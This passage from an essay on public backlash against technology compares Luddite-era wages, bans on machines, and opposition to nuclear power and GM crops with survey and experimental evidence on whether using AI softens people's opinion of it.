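Whether these workers were right to resist depends partly on how long they would have waited for the benefits. Friedrich Engels, co-author of *The Communist Manifesto*, lived in Manchester in the 1840s and thought that industrialists were taking nearly all the gains. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that he was largely right about the preceding decades. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. A knitter who was 25 when the Luddite attacks began would have been 54 by the end of the period of slow wage growth in 1840.

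Allen argues that new technology increased the demand for capital, such as machines and factories, and so raised profits. The owners invested much of these profits, but wages began to keep pace with output only once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology. If he is right, the profits that workers resented also paid for the investment that raised their grandchildren's wages.

The pause may have been much milder than this. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer output estimates and a different price index, and found that output per worker rose by about 38% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by 18%. Two other estimates put real wage growth at 35% and 46.5%, which would close most or all of the gap, though Crafts saw no good reason to prefer them. He also found that workers' share of national income changed little between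 1800 and 1860. The share going to profits rose, but mostly at the expense of landowners' rents. He concluded that economists should look elsewhere for a precedent for AI enriching owners at workers' expense.

Both accounts support the premise that harm can come well before benefits, since both show living standards rising slowly for half a century. Average wages also don't reflect what happened to croppers, whose trade disappeared. But Allen and Crafts differ on why the benefits were slow to arrive, which affects whether delaying machines would have helped. On Allen's figures, output grew much faster than pay, so workers could have gained a good deal by bargaining for a larger share. Crafts thinks the main problem was slow productivity growth, which averaged a little under 0.4% a year before 1830. In that case, keeping machines out would mostly have delayed the benefits for everyone.

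### When governments block machines

Frey (2019) argues in *The Technology Trap*, a history of automation, that for most of history rulers were more likely to side with the workers. Machines that replaced workers could cause riots, and rulers who feared for their position had little to gain from faster growth, so they often banned the machines. On this view, resistance succeeds when those in power fear unrest more than they want growth.

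Frey and Rahbari recount that many European cities banned automatic looms in the 17th century for this reason. These included the ribbon loom, which let one person weave several ribbons at once. Leiden restricted it after weavers rioted, Cologne prohibited it, and in 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout Germany. Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. But Basel had let a merchant bring one in during the 1660s, despite protests from the craft guilds, and the city became one of Europe's main centres of ribbon-making. The bans protected some weavers for decades, but they also shifted trade to Basel.

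Resistance also worked elsewhere. In the early 19th century, Emperor Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology, according to *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a review of Frey's book by the European think tank FEPS. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, Frey writes that a company set out to open a steam-powered cotton mill in Shanghai in 1876, but the craft guilds objected so fiercely that local officials refused to support it.

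Frey thinks Britain was different because its guilds had grown weak and its merchants and manufacturers had influence in Parliament. Britain's rulers also believed they needed new technology to compete with other powers. Governments that see AI as a contest between the United States and China have a similar reason not to slow it down.

But fear of unrest doesn't always help workers. Ministers feared it in 1812 and sent troops. In November 1830 magistrates at North Walsham in Norfolk, with rioters close by, urged farmers to stop using threshing machines and pay higher wages. The home secretary, Lord Melbourne, soon told magistrates not to give way. The magistrates wanted peace in their district and would lose little if local farmers went back to threshing by hand, while the national government had an army and worried that concessions would encourage more riots. Opponents of AI may likewise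 find it easier to win over a town council than a national government.

Frey's thesis is hard to test because historians can usually judge how much a ruler feared unrest or wanted growth only from what the ruler did. The FEPS review also criticises Frey for treating technology as something that arrives on its own. Manufacturers in the industrial revolution deliberately chose machines that let them replace skilled adults with children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Workers with more power might have obtained different machines, which would have helped them more than a few years' delay.

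### Will opponents of AI do any better?

The Transformer essay predicts that the economic backlash against AI will be "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless", like the backlash against machines in the 19th century. It mainly argues that the people who stood to gain from mechanised textiles, mostly through cheaper cloth, greatly outnumbered those who stood to lose, and gained enough to ignore the losers' complaints.

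This claim explains little about 1812. Most adults had no vote, so it hardly mattered how many of them liked cheap cloth, and the government had thousands of soldiers to use against the few who broke machines. If Allen or Crafts is right about wages, most people had not gained much by then either. The claim fits the Swing riots even less well, because farm labourers were the largest group of workers in most English counties and the government suppressed them too.

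The essay is more convincing in its claim that hardly any group of workers has blocked a new technology completely and permanently. But the case for an early backlash requires only a delay. People who want time to write rules for AI in schools or hospitals would welcome even half the delay that the ribbon weavers got. A delay in only some places would help people who fear a catastrophe from frontier development much less.

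AI also threatens people with more influence than the croppers had. The essay concedes that lawyers, doctors, accountants, writers and other professionals make up a far larger part of the population than ever before, and that they have great influence on politics and the media, while the workers hit hardest by the industrial revolution were poorly represented. A reader who replied to it on Transformer thought this made history a poor guide, and also argued that workers displaced by earlier machines could do other useful jobs, while AI may be able to do the new jobs as well.

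Professional influence will probably matter most in licensed occupations. Medical boards and bar associations already help decide who may practise, so they could keep AI out of some work without waiting for a new law. Translators and illustrators have no such protection. Professionals also disagree because their interests differ. A partner in a law firm may profit from software that replaces a trainee, and lawyers may benefit as patients from AI in medicine. Few professionals have any direct say over what AI companies build next.

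Unlike the Luddites, people who lose out from AI can vote, as campaigners against nuclear power could. People also vote on what they expect to happen, and most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says many Americans, judging by the last 20 years of technology, aren't convinced they will be among the winners. If he is right, AI's supporters can't count on a contented majority, even if most people eventually gain.

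But voters who have lost out to machines don't necessarily get a government that restricts machines. Frey and two colleagues found that in 2016 Donald Trump made his largest gains over Mitt Romney's 2012 result in communities where industry had adopted more robots. Once in office, Trump put tariffs on imports but did not restrict robots.

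## What did public opposition do to nuclear power and genetically modified crops?

Many governments have restricted nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops with public support, though governments have seldom restricted robots. In the United States, opposition made nuclear reactors slower and more expensive to build, but weak demand for electricity probably stopped more reactors than opposition did. In Europe, opposition was the main reason farmers grew hardly any GM crops.

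### Opinion on nuclear power since the 1970s

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died and little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened people across the country. In a 1976 Gallup poll, 45% of Americans said they would oppose a nuclear plant in their area. That share rose to 60% in April 1979 and 73% in June 1986, two months after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine.

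Much of the rise in opposition that Gallup recorded between 1976 and 1979 probably happened before the Three Mile Island accident, so Gallup's figures make the accident look more important than it was. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, reports that by October 1978 a Harris poll had already found 56% to 35% opposition to a local plant. Another pollster repeated the question shortly after the accident and got almost the same result.

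Support for building more plants somewhere in the country fell sharply and then partly recovered. In the Harris poll, supporters led opponents by 26 points before the accident, by one point in April, and by 12 points by January 1980. Only 15–20% of people in any poll wanted to close every plant permanently, but 67–75% approved of a temporary moratorium on new plants until the safety questions were resolved. Only 21–26% disapproved when asked about licensing more plants under better safety standards. A politician could have used these polls to justify either a halt or more reactors.

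Opposition hardened during the 1980s, though it isn't clear why. The sociologist Eugene Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, wrote that Americans were ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed after Chernobyl. In March 1999, 60% were against building more plants and 26% were in favour. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, Rosa thought that much of the change coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe and that Chernobyl had little effect. If that is right, people's fear of nuclear weapons had extended to nuclear power stations.

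According to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*, Three Mile Island greatly increased opposition to nuclear power in Canada and Sweden but had very little effect in Japan and West Germany. In France, opposition may have fallen. Direct experience of Chernobyl seems to have mattered more. Mehic's *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (2020) found that people in Swedish municipalities with more fallout were more likely to vote for the anti-nuclear Green Party, after adjusting for their earlier views on nuclear power. Wind and rain determined where the fallout landed, so these places were probably not already turning against nuclear power for some other reason.

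In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. American support for more nuclear power dropped from 47% in October 2010 to 39%, according to SEJ's *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis*. In Gallup's separate polls, support for nuclear energy fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016. Gallup thought the 2016 low had less to do with accidents than with cheap oil and gas, which made nuclear power seem less necessary.

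Support for nuclear power has since recovered. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 61% of Americans were in favour in March 2025, when technology companies were looking for more electricity to run AI data centres. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports a similar rise, from 43% in 2020 to about six in ten. In March 2026, 46% wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share since that question began in 2013, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). But 53% would still oppose a plant in their own area, which is lower than the 55–63% that Gallup recorded between 2001 and 2007 and the seven in ten who now oppose a local AI data centre.

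The American nuclear industry did not recover when public opinion did. Utilities have finished only two of the reactors they began after 1980. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and they were completed years late at more than twice the originally estimated cost. By the time people wanted more reactors, the country had lost most of its experience in building them.

### How opposition added delay and cost

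American opponents of nuclear power rarely got a reactor banned outright, but they could object at each stage of approval. A utility needed one federal licence to build a plant, another to run it, and often a state certificate as well. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that made federal regulators examine the environmental effects of every new plant, which held up licences across the country. In 1976 California prohibited new plants until somebody had solved the problem of nuclear waste.

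After Three Mile Island, federal regulators stopped issuing operating licences for ten months. They also began to require an approved evacuation plan before a plant could run, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). This rule gave local governments new power over plants. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant, and refused to take part in a plan. New York's governor supported the county. The utility finished the plant and tested it at low power, but never sold electricity from it. In 1989 it agreed to close Shoreham, which had cost about $6 billion.

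Shoreham was unusual, but delay made other plants more expensive too, because utilities borrowed heavily to build them. Suppose a utility has borrowed $2 billion for an unfinished plant at 12% interest. A year's delay adds $240 million to the cost, even without further construction. New safety rules could add more, because builders sometimes had to replace finished work.

Some statistical evidence suggests that local politics affected the cost of nuclear plants. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental attitudes and policies, but coal plants did not. High wages or interest rates should have raised the cost of both, so the difference points towards opposition to nuclear power. The study describes its evidence as suggestive, and these states may have differed in other ways that affected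 only nuclear costs. A 1989 review by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, attributed rising nuclear costs partly to an outdated licensing process and to unexpected actions by state agencies and public interest groups.

### Why utilities cancelled 100 reactors

By the end of 1982, American utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, which made up 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered. The Energy Information Administration counted the reasons the utilities gave, listing many reactors under more than one.

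| Reason for cancellation | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | About half |
| Difficulty raising money | 44, including 5 for this reason alone |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37, none for this reason alone |
| Other sources of electricity had become cheaper | 18 |
| The state refused a certificate | 6 |

Utilities had a motive to blame regulators instead of their own forecasts, but they blamed slower growth in demand more often, which makes their explanation more credible. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) also lists it among five main causes, along with finance, regulation, construction problems and doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power.

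Nuclear power's economic trouble began well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Hultman and Koomey calculated in *Three Mile Island* (2013) that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. In a 2011 article, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, they noted that the last order was in 1978 and that utilities later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

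Koomey and Hultman think the accident mattered less than several other problems combined. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only around 3% a year after the oil shocks. Utilities usually keep 15–20% more capacity than they need at the busiest times, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30–41% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which was disastrous for companies that had to borrow for a decade before selling any power.

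Slow demand doesn't fully explain the reactor cancellations, because it affected fossil-fuel plants too. Utilities cancelled only 39 of those between 1972 and 1982, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. According to the Energy Information Administration, reactors were easier to give up because they took longer to build, cost more, and had a less certain final price. Regulation had contributed to all three. Opposition may therefore have influenced which plants utilities cancelled once they no longer needed them all.

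Poorly managed construction also made reactors more expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) examined cost records for American plants and found that building more reactors of the same design did not make them cheaper. For one common design, 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Workers interviewed at the time were idle or otherwise unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because poor management left tools missing and crews in each other's way.

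Safety rules made some of this worse. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the amount of steel and concrete installed per hour of work dropped steeply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident. The cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radiation in, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attributed about 30% of that rise to safety staff and inspections interrupting the work. Safety may also have contributed to other cost increases, but they couldn't separate its effect from other causes. The containment building accounts for only a small part of a plant's cost, so the 30% figure may not apply to the rest of the plant.

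Public hostility explains at most part of the cost of safety rules, since regulators would have tightened some of them after a partial meltdown regardless of public opinion. Koomey and Hultman also point out that costs rose in France, Germany and Britain without a comparable accident. France still came to generate about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. Its government had chosen to build many similar reactors through a state-owned utility, and local opponents had few ways to stop it.

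### Did Chernobyl stop the growth of nuclear power?

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) give public fear a larger role in their preliminary study, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They compared 34 countries that have had nuclear plants and found that growth in the number of working reactors dropped abruptly after 1986, mostly in democracies. They argue that fossil-fuel interests used public fear against nuclear power, a competitor.

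In the 1986 US election cycle, fossil-fuel companies' donations to congressional candidates rose by about 40% relative to other companies' donations, though the estimate is imprecise. Members of Congress who received more of this money were more likely to vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before. Newspapers with more fossil-fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles after the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began making many more speeches against nuclear power, but did not talk more about other health and safety issues.

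These findings are good evidence that organised interests can use public fear, but weaker evidence that Chernobyl caused the slowdown. Reactors take at least five years to build, and often ten, so the number that started up in the late 1980s depended mostly on decisions made before the accident. The study's method implies that the United States lost 173 reactors because of Chernobyl, but American utilities had placed their last reactor order eight years before the accident. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the accident as only one of several causes of the slowdown.

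The doubt about timing affects the study's best-known figure, an estimate that the world lost 318 million years of life to air pollution from coal and other fossil fuels burned in place of the missing reactors. Makarin and colleagues multiplied 389 missing plants by about 816,000 life-years per plant. They warn against taking the result literally, because their pollution data begin in 2001 and they couldn't estimate the risk of further meltdowns. If Chernobyl prevented only a tenth as many plants, the same method still gives a loss of about 32 million life-years.

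Stopping new reactors did not necessarily make nuclear power safer. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept their old reactors running longer, and that old reactors have more accidents.

Votes and political decisions show the effect of opposition more clearly than the worldwide trend does. In Austria, Italy and Germany, opposition kept usable plants from producing electricity. In November 1978, before either accident, Austrians voted by a margin of less than one percentage point against starting a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors soon after Fukushima and the last three in April 2023. Makarin and colleagues cite research that puts the social cost of Germany's closures at €3–8 billion a year, mainly because power stations burned more fossil fuel.

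### Europe stops approving GM crops

Scientists make a GM crop by changing a plant's genes in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. American farmers began planting GM soya and maize widely in 1996. The first large shipments of GM soya reached Europe that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it.

The timing was bad for companies selling GM food. In March 1996 the British government had admitted that people were probably dying from eating beef infected with mad cow disease, after years of saying that beef was safe. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but many Europeans now distrusted officials who told them a food was harmless, and environmental groups such as Greenpeace were campaigning against GM crops. By 1999 the main British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands.

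The European Union (EU) approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law ordered a halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing where it came from. Together they had enough votes to do so. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. By then the EU had adopted the rules and started approving crops again, beginning with a type of sweetcorn for import.

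GM crops still did not spread across European farms after the halt. Farmers there grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, and most of it is in Spain. The German company BASF waited more than ten years for permission to grow a GM potato for industrial starch, received it in 2010, and gave up on the European market two years later. In 2015 the EU let member countries ban GM crops that it had judged safe, and more than half of the countries did.

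Opposition had less effect where shoppers couldn't see the technology. Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year to feed animals, and shops don't have to label the meat, milk and eggs from those animals. Farmers would find the soya expensive to replace, while food manufacturers could easily replace a GM ingredient in a biscuit.

Public opinion of GM food did not improve much after the halt. In Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, support fell between 1996 and 1999. In 2010, 61% of Europeans disagreed that GM food should be encouraged and 23% agreed. Later surveys suggest that people now care less about the issue, but they exaggerate the change. In 2010, 66% said they were worried about GM ingredients, compared with 27% in 2019, but respondents rated each worry separately in 2010 and chose a few from a list in 2019.

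### Why American farmers could go ahead

In 2018, 49% of Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center said genetically modified food was worse for health than other food. Yet more than 90% of the maize, soya and cotton grown in the United States is now genetically modified.

American regulators decided in 1992 to treat a GM food like any other unless its composition had changed in an important way. Companies did not need politicians' approval, and they did not have to label the food until 2022. Most of the crops went into animal feed, oil and syrup. Many Americans had been eating GM ingredients for years before they had an opinion about them.

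American opponents of GM crops succeeded when a few large buyers could refuse a crop. Monsanto stopped selling its insect-resistant potatoes in 2001, after fast-food chains and makers of crisps and chips decided not to use them. In 2004 it shelved a GM wheat, largely because farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. The buyers may not have believed the potatoes or wheat were dangerous, but they could buy ordinary ones at about the same price and saw no reason to upset their customers.

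The early GM crops offered shoppers little benefit. Most resisted insects or survived a weedkiller, which saved farmers money or work, but the food looked and tasted the same. Judging by Efendic and colleagues' experiment, the lack of benefits probably didn't make people more afraid, but it meant few shoppers objected when supermarkets removed the food.

In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes. It was slightly cheaper than ordinary purée, which was enough to win customers before the wider controversy grew. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans, but the supermarkets withdrew it in 1999 as opposition increased. Europeans have been much more willing to accept genetic modification in medicine than in food, including insulin from modified bacteria.

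### Golden Rice

Golden Rice would bring a much larger benefit than cheap tomato purée. It is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The plant scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer reported in 2000 that they had developed the rice, but more than 25 years later hardly anyone eats it.

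Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated the cost of this delay in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014). They treated the approval of the rice in India as a decision the government could postpone. Because approval would be hard to reverse, a government might sensibly wait for more information even if it expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Wesseler and Zilberman estimated the health benefits, then calculated how large the government must have thought the costs of approval were for about ten years of waiting to make sense. They arrived at a figure of at least $199 million a year, which they took as a measure of the opposition's power. They put the loss of health at about 1.4 million life-years in India over the decade.

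The method assumes that the rice was ready and the government chose to wait, so it counts delay from any other cause as evidence of the opposition's power. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much better one did not appear until 2005. In 2016 Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, who studies farming in poor countries, argued that activists were not the main cause of the delay, because breeders still hadn't produced a version that grew well enough. In trials in the Philippines, the rice had yielded less than local varieties. In 2017 Indian researchers reported stunted plants after breeding one version of the trait into a popular local rice.

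Supporters of the rice reply that regulation slowed the breeding itself. Researchers needed permits for field trials, which breeders of ordinary rice don't need, and had to choose one version early because testing several would have cost too much. The science writer Ed Regis, in a 2019 book on Golden Rice, blamed these rules more than Greenpeace. But the rules were partly a response to public fear of GM crops, so opposition may have indirectly caused some of the technical delay. Nobody has separated the effects of opposition from those of technical problems well enough to say how many of the 1.4 million lost life-years opponents are responsible for.

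Opposition's role is clearer in the later delays to Golden Rice. Protesters destroyed a trial plot of it in the Philippines in 2013. The government allowed farmers to grow the rice in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024 after farmers' groups and Greenpeace argued that nobody had shown it to be safe. The health loss there may be smaller than early estimates suggest, because other measures had already reduced vitamin A deficiency. The share of young Filipino children with the deficiency fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008.

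### Europe's new rules for gene editing

Newer methods, which the EU calls "new genomic techniques", let scientists make small changes to a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the resulting plants came under the strict rules for GM crops, although breeders could have produced some of the same changes by older methods.

In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to exempt plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding from most of the GM rules. Companies must label the seeds but not the food. Plants designed to survive weedkillers don't qualify, and crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the old rules.

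The agreement came 27 years after the approvals stopped. The EU created a category for plants that seem closer to ordinary breeding and excluded the trait critics disliked most, but it did not reopen Europe to the crops people had rejected. Campaigners have argued that unlabelled food takes away people's choice, so the agreement may not show whether shoppers have changed their minds.

### When can opposition slow a technology?

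Licensing requirements gave opponents their greatest advantage in both cases. Companies could not run a reactor or sell GM seed in Europe without a licence, so opponents only had to prevent or delay a decision. Five governments could stop every new GM crop in the EU by withholding their votes. Most uses of AI need no such permission, so opponents usually have to get a new law passed to stop them. Medical devices and driverless cars are exceptions, because regulators in many countries must approve them first.

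Large, fixed sites also helped the opponents of nuclear power. A reactor can't be moved once construction has begun, so a county that refuses an evacuation plan can make billions of dollars of work useless. Data centres are also large and visible, so people nearby can delay them. But a company can move its computing elsewhere, while the Shoreham nuclear plant could supply electricity only to the area around Long Island.

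A dramatic accident can turn existing doubts into new rules. In an essay on how soon AI might match human abilities, Trevor Klee predicts that a widely publicised accident will lead to protests and heavy regulation, delaying such AI by decades. His model is Three Mile Island, but the comparison leaves out that by 1979 utilities had already stopped ordering reactors and had too many power stations. An accident would probably do less to stop AI while demand for it is growing quickly. GM crops met fierce opposition without a serious accident, because mad cow disease had already destroyed people's trust. A scandal elsewhere in the technology industry could destroy trust in AI in the same way.

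People also gave up very little when they rejected these technologies. Utilities could burn coal or gas, and food companies could buy ordinary maize. The harms, such as air pollution, were real but hard to see. For many uses of AI, the alternative is to keep people doing the work, which costs more and may put a company at a disadvantage. Users who rely on a chatbot every day would notice its loss immediately. But frontier development is closer to nuclear power, because a government could stop companies from building more powerful AI systems while people kept using the ones they have. They would lose benefits they had never experienced, as Europeans did with GM crops.

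## Do people warm to AI as they use it?

Americans have become more hostile to AI even as more of them use it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey from February in which 49% of adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. About a quarter used them every day. The growing hostility is the opposite of what we would expect if people warmed to a technology once they benefited from it, although there is some experimental evidence that using a chatbot improves people's opinion of AI, at least for a short time.

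### Use has risen while opinion has soured

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a poll from March 2026 with one from April 2025. More people had tried AI by the second poll, and more expected it to do harm.

| US adults | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Expect more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
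| Expect more good than harm in daily life | 38% | 34% |
| Gave no opinion on harm or good | 18% | 11% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |

The share expecting more harm grew by 11 points, but the share expecting more good fell by only four. Most of the growth may therefore have come from people who had no opinion in 2025, rather than from people who had expected more good. People who feel well informed about AI are more likely to be very concerned about it, and also more likely to be very excited. Among those who said they knew a great deal, 50% were very concerned and 12% very excited, compared with 31% and 3% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

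Opinion hasn't moved steadily in one direction, though. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. In Pew's surveys, the share using ChatGPT rose every year over the same period, from 18% to 44%, so something other than use must explain at least one of these changes in opinion.

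Worry about work is a likely cause of the recent rise in hostility to AI, especially among the young. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports a survey of Generation Z (people born from the late 1990s onwards) by Gallup and two education investors, the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures. The share who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year, while the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%. Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, suggested that AI was worsening the prospects of people looking for their first jobs, and noted that the oldest members of the generation were the angriest.

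### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

People in Switzerland became less accepting of AI soon after chatbots became famous. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared a survey of 1,514 Swiss adults from January and February 2022 with one of 1,488 from July and August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and 45% of respondents to the second had tried it.

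Both surveys asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven decisions: identifying fake news on a social network, setting the price of liability insurance, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. On average across the seven, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%, while "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. The shares in between hardly changed. The share of people who thought a human should decide without any advice from AI rose from 18% to 26%. The drop in acceptance was statistically significant for five of the seven decisions according to the study's text, but for only four according to its main figure.

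These changes are moderate for a 17-month period, and they don't show that using ChatGPT put people off. Baumann and colleagues surveyed different people each time, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had changed their mind. Swiss news outlets also wrote far more about AI after ChatGPT appeared, and Baumann's team suspects that stories about its errors and biases made people more sceptical. None of the seven decisions in the survey was one that people would ordinarily ask a chatbot to make for them.

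The Swiss results could still fit the idea that familiarity makes people less hostile to AI. University graduates' views were fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. If graduates were using ChatGPT more, as they often do elsewhere, then opinion worsened most among people who had heard a lot about the technology but had little experience of it.

### Does using AI change people's minds?

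People who use AI like it much more than people who don't. In the Generation Z survey, 38% of daily users felt hopeful about AI, compared with 2% of those who never used it, Gizmodo reported. That gap could exist even if using AI changed nobody's opinion of it, because people who already like a technology are more likely to pick it up. Axios' *AI users see brighter job futures, study says* (2025) gives the same warning about another poll of young people, in which heavy users were more optimistic about their careers.

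Changes among users are more informative. The Walton Family Foundation (2026) reports that even daily users in Generation Z became less positive about AI over the year. It also describes adoption as flat, which makes it less likely that the average fell only because many reluctant people had started using AI every day, perhaps at the insistence of a teacher or employer.

Random assignment solves the problem that people choose for themselves whether to use AI. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age adults in Britain three office tasks in July 2023: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged about half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

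Participants who had just used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them and that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. This is the best evidence that experience softens opinion. But participants used ChatGPT and gave their views in the same session, typically 28 minutes long, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted even a week. All of them also already had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% never used them, and the tasks were ones chatbots do well.

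Using ChatGPT did not change how secure participants felt in their jobs. It did make them more supportive of government retraining schemes, and they placed themselves slightly further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expect to gain from AI may still worry about those who will lose from it. American workers' fears also seem unaffected by use. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years, whether or not they used it at work.

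Experience of AI may also affect people differently when someone else uses it to make decisions about them. In 2023 Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv paid more than 1,500 American online workers to sort expert comments. They randomly told each worker that either an algorithm or a human manager had assigned their task. Several days later, the two groups were about equally supportive of using AI in government decisions such as granting parole. The workers had noticed the difference, since those with the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but they didn't connect it with public policy. Reading arguments about AI did change their views, and King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) presents this contrast between experience and arguments as the main result.

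Only a few studies have followed the same people for longer. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot over several sessions and came to see it as more competent and useful, whether or not the researchers had personalised it. They also felt closer to it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They reported growing dependence on AI, but their positive and negative attitudes to it both weakened. The sample is small, but the same thing plausibly happens with most technologies in daily use. People may stop having strong feelings about a tool they rely on, and people with weak feelings are unlikely to demonstrate for or against it.

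### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis are a useful test because they reached some cities years before others and anyone on the street can watch them drive. GrowSF, a San Francisco campaign group, found that 44% of the city's voters supported robotaxis in September 2023. By July 2025, a year after Waymo opened its robotaxi service to everyone in the city, support had risen to 67%.

The rest of the country changed much less. The motoring organisation AAA found that 68% of American drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car in early 2023, and 61% in early 2025. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI drove worse than people fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026, the largest drop for any task in the survey. Most of those who changed their minds came to think AI drove about as well as people, not better.

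San Francisco therefore fits the prediction that people warm to a technology once they live with it, but the polls can't prove it. GrowSF, which favours robotaxis, asked about allowing them in the city, while AAA asked about fear of riding in one. San Franciscans are also unusually likely to work in technology. And both city polls were taken after companies had been testing the cars there for years.

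The earlier poll was also taken at a bad time for robotaxis. In August 2023 California let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for rides at any hour, although city officials complained that the cars had blocked fire engines. That October a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet, and the state suspended the company's permits. Cruise's owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis. So by the time of the 2025 poll, regulators had removed the company with the worse record. That may explain the growth in support as much as familiarity does, in which case strict regulation helped make the technology popular.

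Other uses of AI may not win people over in the same way. A pedestrian can see whether a robotaxi stops at a crossing, and after seeing a few hundred stop has good reason to worry less. People can't observe AI's effect on the job market or on elections so directly. Taxi drivers also have little reason to warm to robotaxis as they see more of them, because a robotaxi that drives well is a stronger competitor.

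### Is the hostility confined to a vocal minority?

In the Ipsos survey, 57% of respondents called AI bad for society to some degree, though only 17% called it "extremely bad". Optimists about AI sometimes blame the hostility on a vocal minority, but that description roughly fits only the people with extreme views.

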